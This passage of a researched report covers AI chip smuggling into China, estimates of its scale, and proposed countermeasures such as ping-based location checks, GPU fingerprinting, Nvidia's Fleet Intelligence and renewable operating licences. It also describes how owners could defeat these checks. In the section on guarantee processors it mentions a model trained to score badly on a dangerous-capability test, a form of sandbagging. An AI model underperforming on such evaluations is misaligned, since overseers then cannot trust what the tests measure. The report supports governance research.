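Many lawmakers did not accept this. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness". The phrase matters legally because under US export rules, a company that deliberately ignores signs of diversion can count as knowing about it. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, went further and said Huang had repeatedly lied to the public and to investors, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). No court or agency has found that Nvidia broke the law, and Nvidia denies that it did. The "no sell" entry of June 2025 does show that somebody at Nvidia had concerns about Megaspeed, though Huang said he learned of it only later.

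### How many chips smugglers have moved

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers start from known cases and guess at the rest. The most thorough estimate, by Epoch AI, is that chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A newer, faster chip counts as more than one H100 in these figures.

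The researchers estimated both how many chips were diverted from legal supply chains and how many reached users in China. For the first estimate, they added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s. They reduced this total to account for claims that might be false and chips that might never have arrived. In the Super Micro case, for example, they assumed that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers got through. They then scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling. Their middle guess was that a quarter of smuggling is detected, a figure influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but they allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. The result was an estimate of 530,000 H100 equivalents, with a range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

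The estimate from the Chinese end multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year, and adds an allowance for chips that users import without going through the market. The result is about 700,000 chips, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

The closeness of the two figures is only slightly reassuring. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly nine-tenths of the listed allegations, so the first figure depends heavily on one case that has not come to trial and one unexplained gap in an inventory. The combined range is narrower than either separate range because the researchers averaged the two estimates. Averaging reduces uncertainty only to the extent that the estimates' errors are independent, and both estimates rely on some of the same press reports. The range should probably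 be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with this one. CNAS estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. Some of its evidence came from 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, where sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS (2025) calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimated that the equivalent of 452,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025. The three estimates are not independent, because Zakaria started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

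Customs statistics are a more independent check on these estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, but a gap of more than $3 billion on a single route is what one would expect if smuggling were as large as estimated, and it would be hard to explain if only a few thousand chips were smuggled.

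These quantities are large for China. The publicly alleged cases equal about a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or made itself, which implies that the legal and domestic total was roughly 1.2 million H100 equivalents. If another 660,000 were smuggled, they would make up about a third of China's computing power. The share would be about a fifth with the low estimate and more than half with the high one. Zakaria's count of China's total is larger, about 2.7 million, partly because it includes computing power that Chinese companies use through Western cloud services. A colleague who estimated the total from demand got 2.8 million, as reported in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, but admitted to a good deal of guesswork. The 660,000 smuggled equivalents would be about a quarter of either total.

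### How much the smuggling matters

Nvidia and its critics disagree partly because they compare the smuggling with different totals. Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggled computing power is only about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the time. Nvidia could therefore sample its customers' data centres, as Huang said it did, and find nothing wrong at nearly all of them. But export controls are meant to limit China's computing power, and the smuggled share of that is perhaps ten times as large.

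China would also struggle to replace these chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has long argued that export controls help Chinese rivals by leaving the market to them. He may be right over a decade, but that is an argument against the controls themselves, not evidence that smuggling is harmless while they are in force.

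A better argument for Nvidia's side is that the US government has been willing to let many chips go to China legally. It has approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies, more than Epoch AI's central estimate of the total number smuggled, though Nvidia later stopped shipping. It would be odd to call smuggled H100s a grave threat while licensing H200s, which are better. This argument does not cover Blackwell chips, which the government still wants to keep out of China. Epoch AI estimates that they made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025.

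The critics mainly fear military use of the chips. C4ADS found that most of the universities and institutes in its purchase records have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. But the records cover only 56 chips, far too few to train a frontier model. They are evidence of who can get restricted chips, but give little indication of how much computing power the Chinese military has.

Whether smuggling helps China build frontier models depends on how many of the chips end up in one place. The Super Micro servers alone may have held the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s, more than the 100,000 that a frontier developer might use. A company that got most of them could train a very large model, but the effect would be smaller if brokers split them among dozens of buyers, as they seem to do with much of the trade. The Shanghai site is worth watching because local media say it is designed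 for as many as 800,000 servers, though the restricted hardware that reporters have identified there is a tiny fraction of that.

Nvidia's earlier position that there was no chip diversion to worry about can no longer be defended, and Huang has dropped it. Critics are right that enough chips are smuggled to matter to China, but they have not shown that these chips were used to train any particular frontier model or weapon.

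### Why enforcement is weak

BIS posts only a few officers abroad to check on exports, and in 2025 a single one covered all of Southeast Asia. The agency can therefore visit only a small share of buyers, and each visit takes planning. The conspirators in the Super Micro case allegedly had time to prepare replicas, boxes and stickers before the inspector came.

Sellers do much of the checking themselves, but their sales staff lose money when a deal falls through. At Super Micro, a co-founder who sat on the board was among those accused of undermining the compliance team. Nvidia's own inspections can also fail. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to inspect the installation in person, yet Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips among those diverted.

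Chips also pass through many companies between Nvidia and the final user. Nvidia sells chips to companies such as Super Micro and Gigabyte, which build them into servers and sell those to distributors and cloud companies, which may resell them. Each seller knows its own customer but may not know who that customer sells to. Prosecutors can later trace the sales through emails and bank records, but by then the servers have been in China for months or years.

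A chip's maker usually loses track of it after the sale. Huang told senators that Nvidia now has software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but the records available for most chips already sold are invoices and serial numbers. Reporters used a serial number to trace the Shanghai rack to Gigabyte, which had built it. Gigabyte declined to tell them who had bought the rack or when, and nobody has publicly explained how it got to Shanghai.

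## Checking where a chip is

Timing how quickly a chip answers a message can show roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a prompt answer must come from nearby. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Asher Brass and Onni Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposed using this method, called delay-based or ping-based location verification, to check AI chips after they are sold. Brass and Aarne found that chip companies could probably add it soon through software alone, because modern data-centre chips already hold a private key and can sign messages with it.

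El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares checking a chip's location to Apple's Find My, which shows people where they left their phone. A phone works out its own position, largely from GPS satellites, and reports it. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. In a delay-based check, somebody else works out how far away the chip can be, and the chip never reports a position.

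### Turning a delay into a distance

The check needs a landmark server, a computer that the chip's maker or a government runs at a known place.

1. The landmark picks a long random number, sends it to the chip and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key, as it does in attestation, and sends back the signature.
3. The landmark stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows which chip answered.
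4. The landmark halves the time and multiplies it by the speed of the signal. The result is the greatest distance at which the chip can be.

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a landmark in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip within 6 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 1,200 km there and back, so the chip is within 600 km of the landmark. The nearest part of China, leaving aside disputed islands in the South China Sea, is Hainan, about 2,000 km away. A round trip of 4,000 km takes at least 20 milliseconds, so the chip cannot be in Hainan or anywhere else in China.

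A circle with a 600 km radius around Singapore also includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so this reply rules out China but doesn't show whether the chip is in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. More landmarks would narrow down the location, since the chip has to be inside every landmark's circle.

The owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. An owner who could predict the random number could get around this by having the signature ready in Singapore before the landmark sent the challenge. Radio links and lasers between satellites are faster than fibre, carrying signals at nearly 300 km per millisecond, which would cut the round trip to Hainan to about 13 milliseconds. A cautious calculation would therefore use 300 km per millisecond, which would widen the 6-millisecond circle to a radius of 900 km and still leave China well outside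 it.

Chips also seem further away than they are, even when nobody is cheating, because cables rarely run straight, routers add delay, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. For a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from a landmark in Singapore, a cable 50% longer than the straight line and a 2-millisecond delay from routers and signing would raise the reply time from 3 milliseconds to 6.5. That reply would show only that the chip is within 650 km of Singapore, which is still enough to rule out China. The same delay would make the check useless in Hanoi, about 140 km from the Chinese border. A landmark there would need a reply within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, and routers and signing alone would take longer than that.

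Some real connections are much worse. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a LessWrong post, reports how long the Amazon and Microsoft clouds took to reply to one spot in British Columbia in September 2024. Amazon's replies came back several times faster. The delays to Microsoft's servers were so long that the calculated distances stretched across the Pacific. The post doubles every distance by using the whole round-trip time instead of half, but this doesn't change how much faster Amazon's replies were.

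Landmarks therefore have to be close to the data centres they check and have good network connections. A landmark inside the owner's building would give the tightest limit on where a chip could be, as long as the owner could not move it with the chips.

A late reply proves very little about where a chip is, because the chip may be in China or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection. The check therefore works only if the rules require the owner to keep producing replies fast enough to rule out forbidden locations.

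### Tests on real chips

Transformer reports a successful demonstration of the method on Nvidia's H100, using Google Cloud Run, a service for running programs on Google's servers, to supply the landmarks. The demonstration is evidence that an H100 can answer a timed challenge over ordinary cloud servers. Transformer gives no error rates, so it is unclear how often the method would reject a chip whose claimed location is true or accept one whose claimed location is false.

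Google also tracks the location of its own AI chips across its data centres, according to two sources in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. This is an easier problem, because Google owns both the chips and the buildings and has no reason to falsify the chips' locations.

Nvidia has said that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop", a statement often quoted by the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for such checks. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who wants to make location checks compulsory, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could certainly do it but had never put this in writing, according to the news site Infobae. Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The industry's main American trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the proposed requirements untested and possibly unworkable.

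### How an owner could cheat

A smuggler could leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia to receive the challenges and relay them to the real chip in China, which has the key needed to answer them. But a round trip between Singapore and Shanghai takes at least 38 milliseconds. A landmark in Singapore that accepted only replies within 10 milliseconds would reject the relayed answer and still pass a chip that was actually in Kuala Lumpur.

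The relay would defeat a check that looked only at internet addresses, because the computer in the middle has a Malaysian one. Addresses can also make chips outside China appear to be inside it. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300s, which are Blackwell chips, on servers with Chinese internet addresses. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports Lava's warning that this was not conclusive, since the owner might have routed traffic through China from hardware elsewhere. If the chips were elsewhere, a signed reply to a nearby landmark outside China would have shown that.

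A more patient cheat might delay a chip's replies from the day of installation, so that 40 milliseconds looked normal for that site. After moving the chip to Shanghai, the owner would remove the delay, and the landmark would measure the same reply time as before. The defence is to compare each reply time with the time expected for the distance to the forbidden country, never with the chip's past replies. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that artificially slow replies would look suspicious.

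Stealing the key is a much more serious attack. An owner who extracts a chip's private key can put it in a cheap computer in Malaysia and ship the chip to China. The computer then signs every challenge on time. The key is hard to reach inside the chip's silicon, but laboratories have equipment for this kind of work. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) mentions focused ion beams, which can cut into a chip's circuits, and laser scanning microscopes. In the TEE.fail attack of 2025, researchers obtained attestation keys from server processors with fairly cheap equipment.

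Selling smuggled chips in bulk makes key theft harder. If every chip has its own key, a smuggler with 2,400 chips has to repeat the extraction 2,400 times, and each chip has to survive it to be sold. A flaw that let software read the keys would remove both obstacles. The chip maker might not notice the theft either, because a stolen key that works normally gives it no reason to revoke that key.

The easiest way to evade these checks is to disconnect the chip, so that it receives no challenges. The chip can still train models, because training doesn't require a connection to the outside world. To counter this, Brass and Aarne suggest combining the checks with a central registry that records who is responsible for each chip. If a chip stopped responding, the authorities could ask its registered owner to produce it, and refuse to allow further sales to that owner until they did.

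Chips can also fail to reply for innocent reasons. They spend weeks in boxes before anyone plugs them in, and IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* acknowledges that delay-based checks provide little information during shipping and storage. A smuggler could use those weeks to get the chips to China. Storage was also one possible explanation for the roughly 50,000 GPUs missing from Nvidia's count at Megaspeed. A deadline for the first reply would require the buyer to explain such a gap within, say, three months, instead of leaving investigators still asking about it after two years.

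These defences would have made the alleged Super Micro scheme much harder, because a replica server with a real serial number on it has no key and cannot sign anything. The conspirators would have had to extract thousands of keys or invent excuses for the missing signatures. AI Frontiers similarly argues that even imperfect checks could warn BIS early and help it decide where to send its few investigators. Some of the engineers in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* expect determined owners to defeat the checks easily. They are probably right about a government that wants a few hundred chips, but less likely to be right about brokers who move tens of thousands and need to make a profit on each.

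### Fingerprints in place of keys

Wayne Tee and Jonathan Happel want to stop relying on keys. Two GPUs of the same model are never quite identical, because manufacturing leaves tiny differences in their circuits. If a program could measure those differences, it could identify a chip by its hardware, and there would be no key to steal.

The program identifies a GPU by the order in which its processors reach a shared counter. An H200 contains more than a hundred of these small processors, which work in parallel. In each round, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) on each processor tries to read the counter and add one to it. The number a thread reads is its place in the order. The program repeats this over many rounds and joins the results into a long list of numbers, which is the fingerprint. The order differs from one GPU to the next in a fairly stable way.

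If a chip had only one fixed fingerprint, the owner could record it and replay it from anywhere. The program therefore takes a seed, a number that determines which threads race and how long each one waits before starting. Different seeds produce different fingerprints on the same chip. Before selling the chip, the maker would run the program with many secret seeds and store the fingerprints. Later, a landmark would send one of those seeds, time the reply and compare the fingerprint with the stored one.

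Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s from a cloud provider and ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, 480 runs in total. They used eight of every ten runs as the stored record and tried to identify the GPU from the other two by finding the stored fingerprint with the smallest total difference. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%). Using the better match from two runs raised this to 100% (98.5% to 100%). In another test, on eight GPUs with 16 seeds, fingerprints from different seeds were clearly distinct.

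This is a good result for 24 chips, but the test differs slightly from what a landmark has to do. Tee and Happel asked which of 24 known GPUs had produced a fingerprint, so the closest match was always one of them. A landmark has to distinguish the right chip from anything else, including a chip it has no record of or a simulation. That requires a cut-off for how much a fingerprint may differ from the one on record, and the important error rate is how often a wrong chip falls under it. The two researchers acknowledge that they need to test many more GPUs and seeds. They also don't know whether a fingerprint survives transport, restarts, changes in temperature and years of use.

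Timing is a bigger obstacle. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, and a reply from Hainan would take only 14 milliseconds longer than one from 600 km away, a difference of about half a per cent of the running time. An owner who made the program run half a per cent faster, perhaps by running the chip above its normal speed, could move it from Malaysia to Hainan without the move showing up in the landmark's measurements. Tee and Happel recognise that faster or irregular running times would hide a move. To be useful against smuggling to China from nearby countries, the program would have to be far shorter or its running time almost perfectly constant.

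The maker also has to prepare the seeds in advance. With eight stored runs per seed, as in the test, one check a week for five years would require about 100 minutes of measurement on every chip before it left the factory, which is feasible. But the method can't check the millions of chips that Nvidia has already sold unless somebody measures them while their location is certain.

The strongest attack would be to build a model of the chip that could predict its fingerprint for any seed. Tee and Happel cannot rule this out, and suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs so that an attacker can't know which one the landmark will send next. For now, a fingerprint would be most useful as a second check alongside the key, where its slowness matters less. It could expose a cheap computer that held a stolen key, even if the signature were used for the timing.

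### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has a tool that reports on chips after their sale, although it was introduced mainly to help customers run their data centres. The customer installs a small program called an agent on each server. According to Nvidia, the agent records how busy the GPUs are, their power use and temperature, the state of the connections between them, and any errors. It sends these readings to an Nvidia cloud service, where the customer can see every machine on a dashboard. The service is free and the agent's code is public. The agent cannot change anything on the server. When Nvidia announced the tool in December 2025, it stressed that the tool was optional and that its GPUs have no hardware tracking or kill switches. Tracking and kill switches were a sensitive subject because Chinese regulators had asked about hidden access.

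Once a day, or on demand, Fleet Intelligence also checks that each GPU is genuine and is running unaltered firmware, the basic software built into it. This is ordinary attestation, and the tool offers it only for Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It can monitor the older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but does not attest them. The H100 demonstration shows that Hopper chips can be attested, and they remain attractive to smugglers.

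It is less clear how the tool locates a chip. According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an Nvidia official said in December 2025 that the tool would estimate a chip's position from communication delays to Nvidia's servers. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the estimate would be about as accurate as looking up an internet address. But Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes no such measurement. In the guide, customers sort their own machines into "compute zones", such as a data centre or a country. These labels help an honest company find a broken server, but a dishonest one could label a rack in Shanghai as being in Kuala Lumpur.

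Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that smugglers won't install a voluntary tool. Nvidia has since started to make it compulsory for some customers. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* adds that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software.

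On 30 November, the day before Jensen Huang's private questioning in Congress, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds") to use the Fleet Intelligence tool. The tool will verify which chips these companies have and where, for audits by BIS, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

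That is fewer GPUs than Megaspeed alone imported, and Fleet Intelligence probably covers no more than one or two per cent of the world's AI chips. The new requirement should raise coverage considerably, but Nvidia has not given most of the details that would determine its effect. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that the company did not say when the requirement starts or how audits will confirm location. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, Nvidia has not announced any penalties either.

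The requirement targets the right kind of company, since Megaspeed was a neocloud. It would be less effective against a shell company that doesn't call itself a neocloud, buys servers from a distributor and vanishes. To catch that company, Nvidia would have to expect a timely reply from every chip it sells, whoever the buyer is, and follow up when one doesn't arrive.

### Signals, inspections and sworn statements

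Governments could also send inspectors, or have buyers swear that the chips are where they should be. Sworn statements cost almost nothing to collect, and they are useful mostly because a buyer who lies in writing is easier to prosecute. They do little to stop someone already committing a more serious crime. The Super Micro defendants, for example, allegedly forged end-user documents routinely.

An inspector can detect things that a landmark cannot, such as chips still in their boxes or a hall without enough power for its machines. But inspections are slow, and each one shows a site on only one day. Their usefulness also depends on what the inspector checks. For example, having each machine sign a random number would have exposed the alleged Super Micro dummies in minutes.

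Remote video is cheaper than a visit. IAPS warns that it is also easier to stage, particularly now that AI can generate convincing footage.

The most direct comparison comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published a study of how far each method could improve the enforcement of export controls. They judged ping-based checks and physical inspections the two best methods, and pings were more cost-effective in a cost-benefit analysis. CSET's *Export controls* says that the best system would probably use pings, supported by a small number of inspections. Infobae reports that MIT Technology Review considers signals the hardest of the three main options to evade.

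Cost estimates for a ping system vary widely. Brass and Aarne estimate less than $1 million to set one up and maintain it for several years. A later IAPS estimate, which Transformer cites, is that the world would need 100 to 500 new landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that price, $1 million would pay for only about a dozen landmarks over three years, so Brass and Aarne must be assuming a much smaller or cheaper network. Renting existing cloud servers, as in the H100 demonstration, might lower the cost. Even $12.5 million is about a fortieth of the value of the Super Micro servers that allegedly reached China within a few weeks in 2025.

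Employees cost more than landmarks. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, expects BIS to need ten more employees if it has to make exporters adopt audits, legal attestations or location trackers. At an average of $240,000 a year each, they would cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031. This estimate covers paperwork such as regulations, licences and reports, and excludes what exporters would spend, but it gives a rough price for an official's time. One BIS employee costs about as much as ten landmarks, and a landmark can challenge every chip within range every day.

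CSET's combination of pings and inspections makes sense because the two methods have different weaknesses. Pings can check thousands of sites cheaply, but they can't locate a chip that is switched off. An inspector can open the box to look for it, but has time for only a few sites. If pings clear most buyers, BIS can send its few officers to those whose chips respond late or not at all. Buyers would also find it harder to prepare for these visits if BIS could arrive unannounced soon after a chip stopped responding.

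### Location without a user or an off switch

A landmark can establish that a chip is in Malaysia, but not who is using it. A Chinese company can rent that chip over the internet without changing the landmark's measurements. TecnoAndroid makes this point about Fleet Intelligence, and it is why the US government has had to write separate rules on remote access. Enforcing those rules requires information about customers, such as contracts, payments and the identity of whoever logs in.

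Another kind of fingerprinting uses a finished model's weights to identify the type of chip that trained it. In November 2026, the research group UnemploymentLabs examined the published weights of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.1. A GPU divides the work of generating a model's random starting weights among its internal processors. Hopper chips have 132 of these and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, so each type leaves a slightly different statistical pattern in the weights. The researchers reproduced the process and found that the patterns in these models matched Blackwell, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using ...*. This is strong evidence of which chips the developers used, but it doesn't show where the chips were. The developers may have used smuggled chips in China or legally rented chips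 abroad.

A location check also does not disable a smuggled chip. Jacobs notes that Nvidia could see one of its GPUs running in a forbidden country but could not switch it off. If the chip is in Malaysia, the local authorities can seize it, but once it is in China, American officials can only block further sales to the company that lost it. The new owner can keep training models on the chip for years.

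## Chips that need a licence to run

A smuggled chip would be worth much less if it stopped working when its licence expired. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed that all high-performance data-centre AI chips be built to require such a licence, which it calls an operating licence. It resembles the product key that unlocks paid software, except that the chip's maker or a regulator has to renew it from time to time.

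The new owner of a smuggled chip could block a command to switch it off by disconnecting the chip, just as with location checks. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, the researcher James Petrie (2025) therefore favours a dead man's switch, named after the handle that a train driver has to keep holding down. The chip stops when an expected message fails to arrive, so disconnecting it doesn't help the new owner.

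### How a licence works

The CNAS design relies on a security module, a hardened version of the security processor that large GPUs already contain. The module checks that the chip's firmware is genuine and up to date. Where the rules require a licence, it also checks that the chip has a valid one issued only for that chip. If either check fails, the module blocks the chip.

The firmware check protects the licence check. Sooner or later somebody will find a bug that lets owners skip the licence, and owners who want to exploit it won't willingly install the fix. Under the CNAS design, they have to install it or lose the use of the chip.

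Bill Foster, a congressman and former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, described a version of the scheme in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk to AI safety researchers. In his version, the chip would not need a permanent internet connection. The scheme would work roughly as follows.

1. Before export, the issuer signs a licence that names the chip and is valid for, say, six months.
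2. Each time the chip starts, it checks the signature and compares the expiry date with a clock that the owner cannot reset. Foster says Nvidia's GPU modules already contain a suitable timer.
3. Before the six months are up, the owner applies for a new licence. The issuer can set conditions, such as a recent location check or a report on how the owner is using the chip.
4. If the old licence expires and no new one has arrived, the chip won't start.

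Suppose a distributor in Malaysia sends a rack to Shanghai one month after renewing its licences. The rack will run for another five months. A shorter licence would reduce this time, but the owner would have to renew more often. This version checks the licence only at start-up, so a machine that nobody switched off could keep running after the licence expired. The designers could prevent this by repeating the check while the chip is running.

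A more serious weakness is that a licence does not reveal diversion. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, a front company in Southeast Asia posed as the user of the servers. That company could have applied for renewals twice a year and emailed the licences to China. The issuer would need other evidence to refuse a renewal, such as a late reply to a location check or the findings of an inspector's visit. CNAS accepts that licences would need to be supported by a system for tracking who owns each chip and by some inspections.

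Location checks and licences work much better together against smuggling, though Foster calls them independent measures. He describes a data centre in Singapore that Nvidia inspected and approved, but which was empty a week or two later. A location check might have revealed that the chips had gone, but only a licence could have stopped them from working afterwards.

### How hard the owner will try

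How much protection the module needs depends on who owns the chip. CNAS distinguishes three settings, which it calls minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. An adversary here is anyone who tries to get round the mechanism, including an ordinary company that wants to avoid a regulation.

In a minimally adversarial setting, owners have little reason to attack the chip, so protection against casual tampering may be enough. A covert adversary, such as a cloud company in Malaysia that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, will cheat but has to hide it. A tamper-evident chip might deter it if inspectors visited occasionally. An open adversary, such as a military laboratory in China, doesn't mind if the US government finds out. Evidence of tampering would not deter it, so the chip itself has to withstand the attack.

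CNAS proposes introducing the technology in stages, in roughly this order. Chip makers would start with a firmware update that adds a simple licence to chips bound for countries with a high risk of diversion. Later chips would be tamper-evident, and eventually tamper-proof.

The firmware stage works only if owners cannot start the chip with other software, and Foster worries that they may be able to. He says Nvidia's public documents are inconsistent about whether its GPUs have a debug mode that bypasses secure boot. The chip also needs rollback protection, which prevents the owner from reinstalling older firmware that doesn't require a licence. Owners of chips already in China would have no reason to install the firmware update.

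CNAS estimates that leading chip companies would need between 18 months and four years of serious technical work to achieve adequate hardware security. If they had started when the report came out in January 2024, they would have finished between mid-2025 and January 2028. Petrie writes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and longer to replace the hardware already in use.

Older chips could become unimportant fairly soon, however. Petrie cites an estimate by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. At that rate, if every new chip needed a licence from a certain date, older chips would provide half of the total computing power after ten months and a quarter after twenty.

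### Rules enforced inside a sealed box

The CNAS licence mainly controls whether a chip may run, but a later design could also control what it may run. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues describe this design, which they developed for ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). Each AI chip would share a tamper-proof enclosure with its memory and a second chip, called a guarantee processor.

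The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, and can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction. This would let it enforce fairly detailed rules. For example, it could require a licence only for training runs above a certain size. It could also stop the chip from working unless a nearby landmark server confirmed the chip's location, or encrypt a finished model so that only certain other chips could run it.

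The processors could also prove facts about a model without revealing the model itself. If 10,000 chips trained a model together, each processor could count the operations on its own chip. The processors could then add up the counts and sign a statement that the run took fewer than 10^26 operations. A rival government could check the signature without learning the exact number or how the model works. Petrie and colleagues hope this would let countries that distrust each other make agreements about AI.

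The enclosure protects both chips from physical tampering by their owner. If its sensors detect an attempt to open it, a separate circuit erases the secret keys, and the processor can no longer sign anything. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) describes the first version of the design, in which the circuit also destroyed the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses inside it. The 2025 version makes destroying the chip optional, which is probably wise, since a false alarm could otherwise ruin an expensive chip.

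The guarantee processor has a harder job than a licence checker. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), it needs a reliable clock, a secure source of random numbers, and enough speed to do its calculations while the AI chip is working. It should also survive attacks that get past the enclosure. Some of the proposed rules raise problems that better hardware won't solve. For example, a rule might forbid further training once a model reaches a dangerous score on a test, but a developer could train the model to do badly on it. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem.

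The processor would have to install an update regularly, perhaps every three months, or it would block the AI chip. Whoever signs the updates would therefore have the same power as a licence issuer. The signer could be the chip's owner, one regulator or a group of states, depending on how the buyers and governments set up the system.

### Thousands of switches instead of one

If a single security module checks the licence, an attacker who disturbs the voltage at the right moment, or finds one flaw, can unlock the whole chip. Petrie's embedded off-switches spread the check across thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, each of which also does a simple job that the chip needs, such as directing packets of data left or right. If enough blocks stop, the chip's results come out wrong.

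Each block keeps a counter of how much work it may still do. The counter starts at zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random number, and the owner sends it to the issuer, who signs it to produce a licence. The block checks the signature and raises its counter, which then falls by one with every operation. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its job. An old licence won't work because it contains an old random number.

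This design has no secret for a thief to extract. The block needs only the issuer's public key, which the manufacturer builds into the circuit, and the issuer keeps the private key. In attestation, by contrast, every chip holds a private key that an attacker can try to steal. The block also needs no clock, because it counts operations instead of months.

Turning off the power also resets the counters. A smuggler has to unplug a chip to ship it, so the chip would arrive in Shanghai with no allowance left, whereas one with Foster's licence might run for months. The smuggler could still email the chip's random numbers to a front company, which could request a new licence, so the issuer would still need a location check or an inspection. Legitimate owners would also need a new licence after every power cut.

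Petrie calculates that each block needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly to check signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, only 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

The main attacker Petrie imagines is a secret private project that spends $1 billion to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That is up to $100,000 a chip, about twice the price per chip in the $120 million smuggling order for 2,400 chips. Editing the circuits with a focused ion beam would require thousands of precise cuts on every chip, and most ion beam machines can't resolve parts as small as those on a modern chip. Each block's security circuits would also sit beside the circuits that do the block's useful work, so a slightly misplaced cut could break the chip.

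However, thousands of copies of one circuit all share its flaws. If software can exploit a flaw in the signature check, the same attack may work on every copy at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use different kinds of cryptography and some that use none. An attacker might also find a way to do useful calculations without passing through any block, so somebody would have to audit the chip's layout for gaps. Redundancy on the chip doesn't help if a thief steals the issuer's private key, which can produce valid licences for every block.

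### What exists so far

Chip companies already make many of the necessary parts, such as secure boot and attestation, and CNAS notes that some commercial hardware requires an operating licence. But by December 2026, no major AI chip maker appeared to have announced a chip that uses these parts to enforce a renewable licence against an owner who wants to bypass it.

In November 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, and the start-up Mithril Security demonstrated a related idea. They used the security module of an Intel processor to prevent unauthorised use of an AI model, according to Wired (2024). The demonstration locked one model on an ordinary processor. It is some evidence that the cryptography works, but little evidence about whether a GPU could resist an owner with laboratory equipment.

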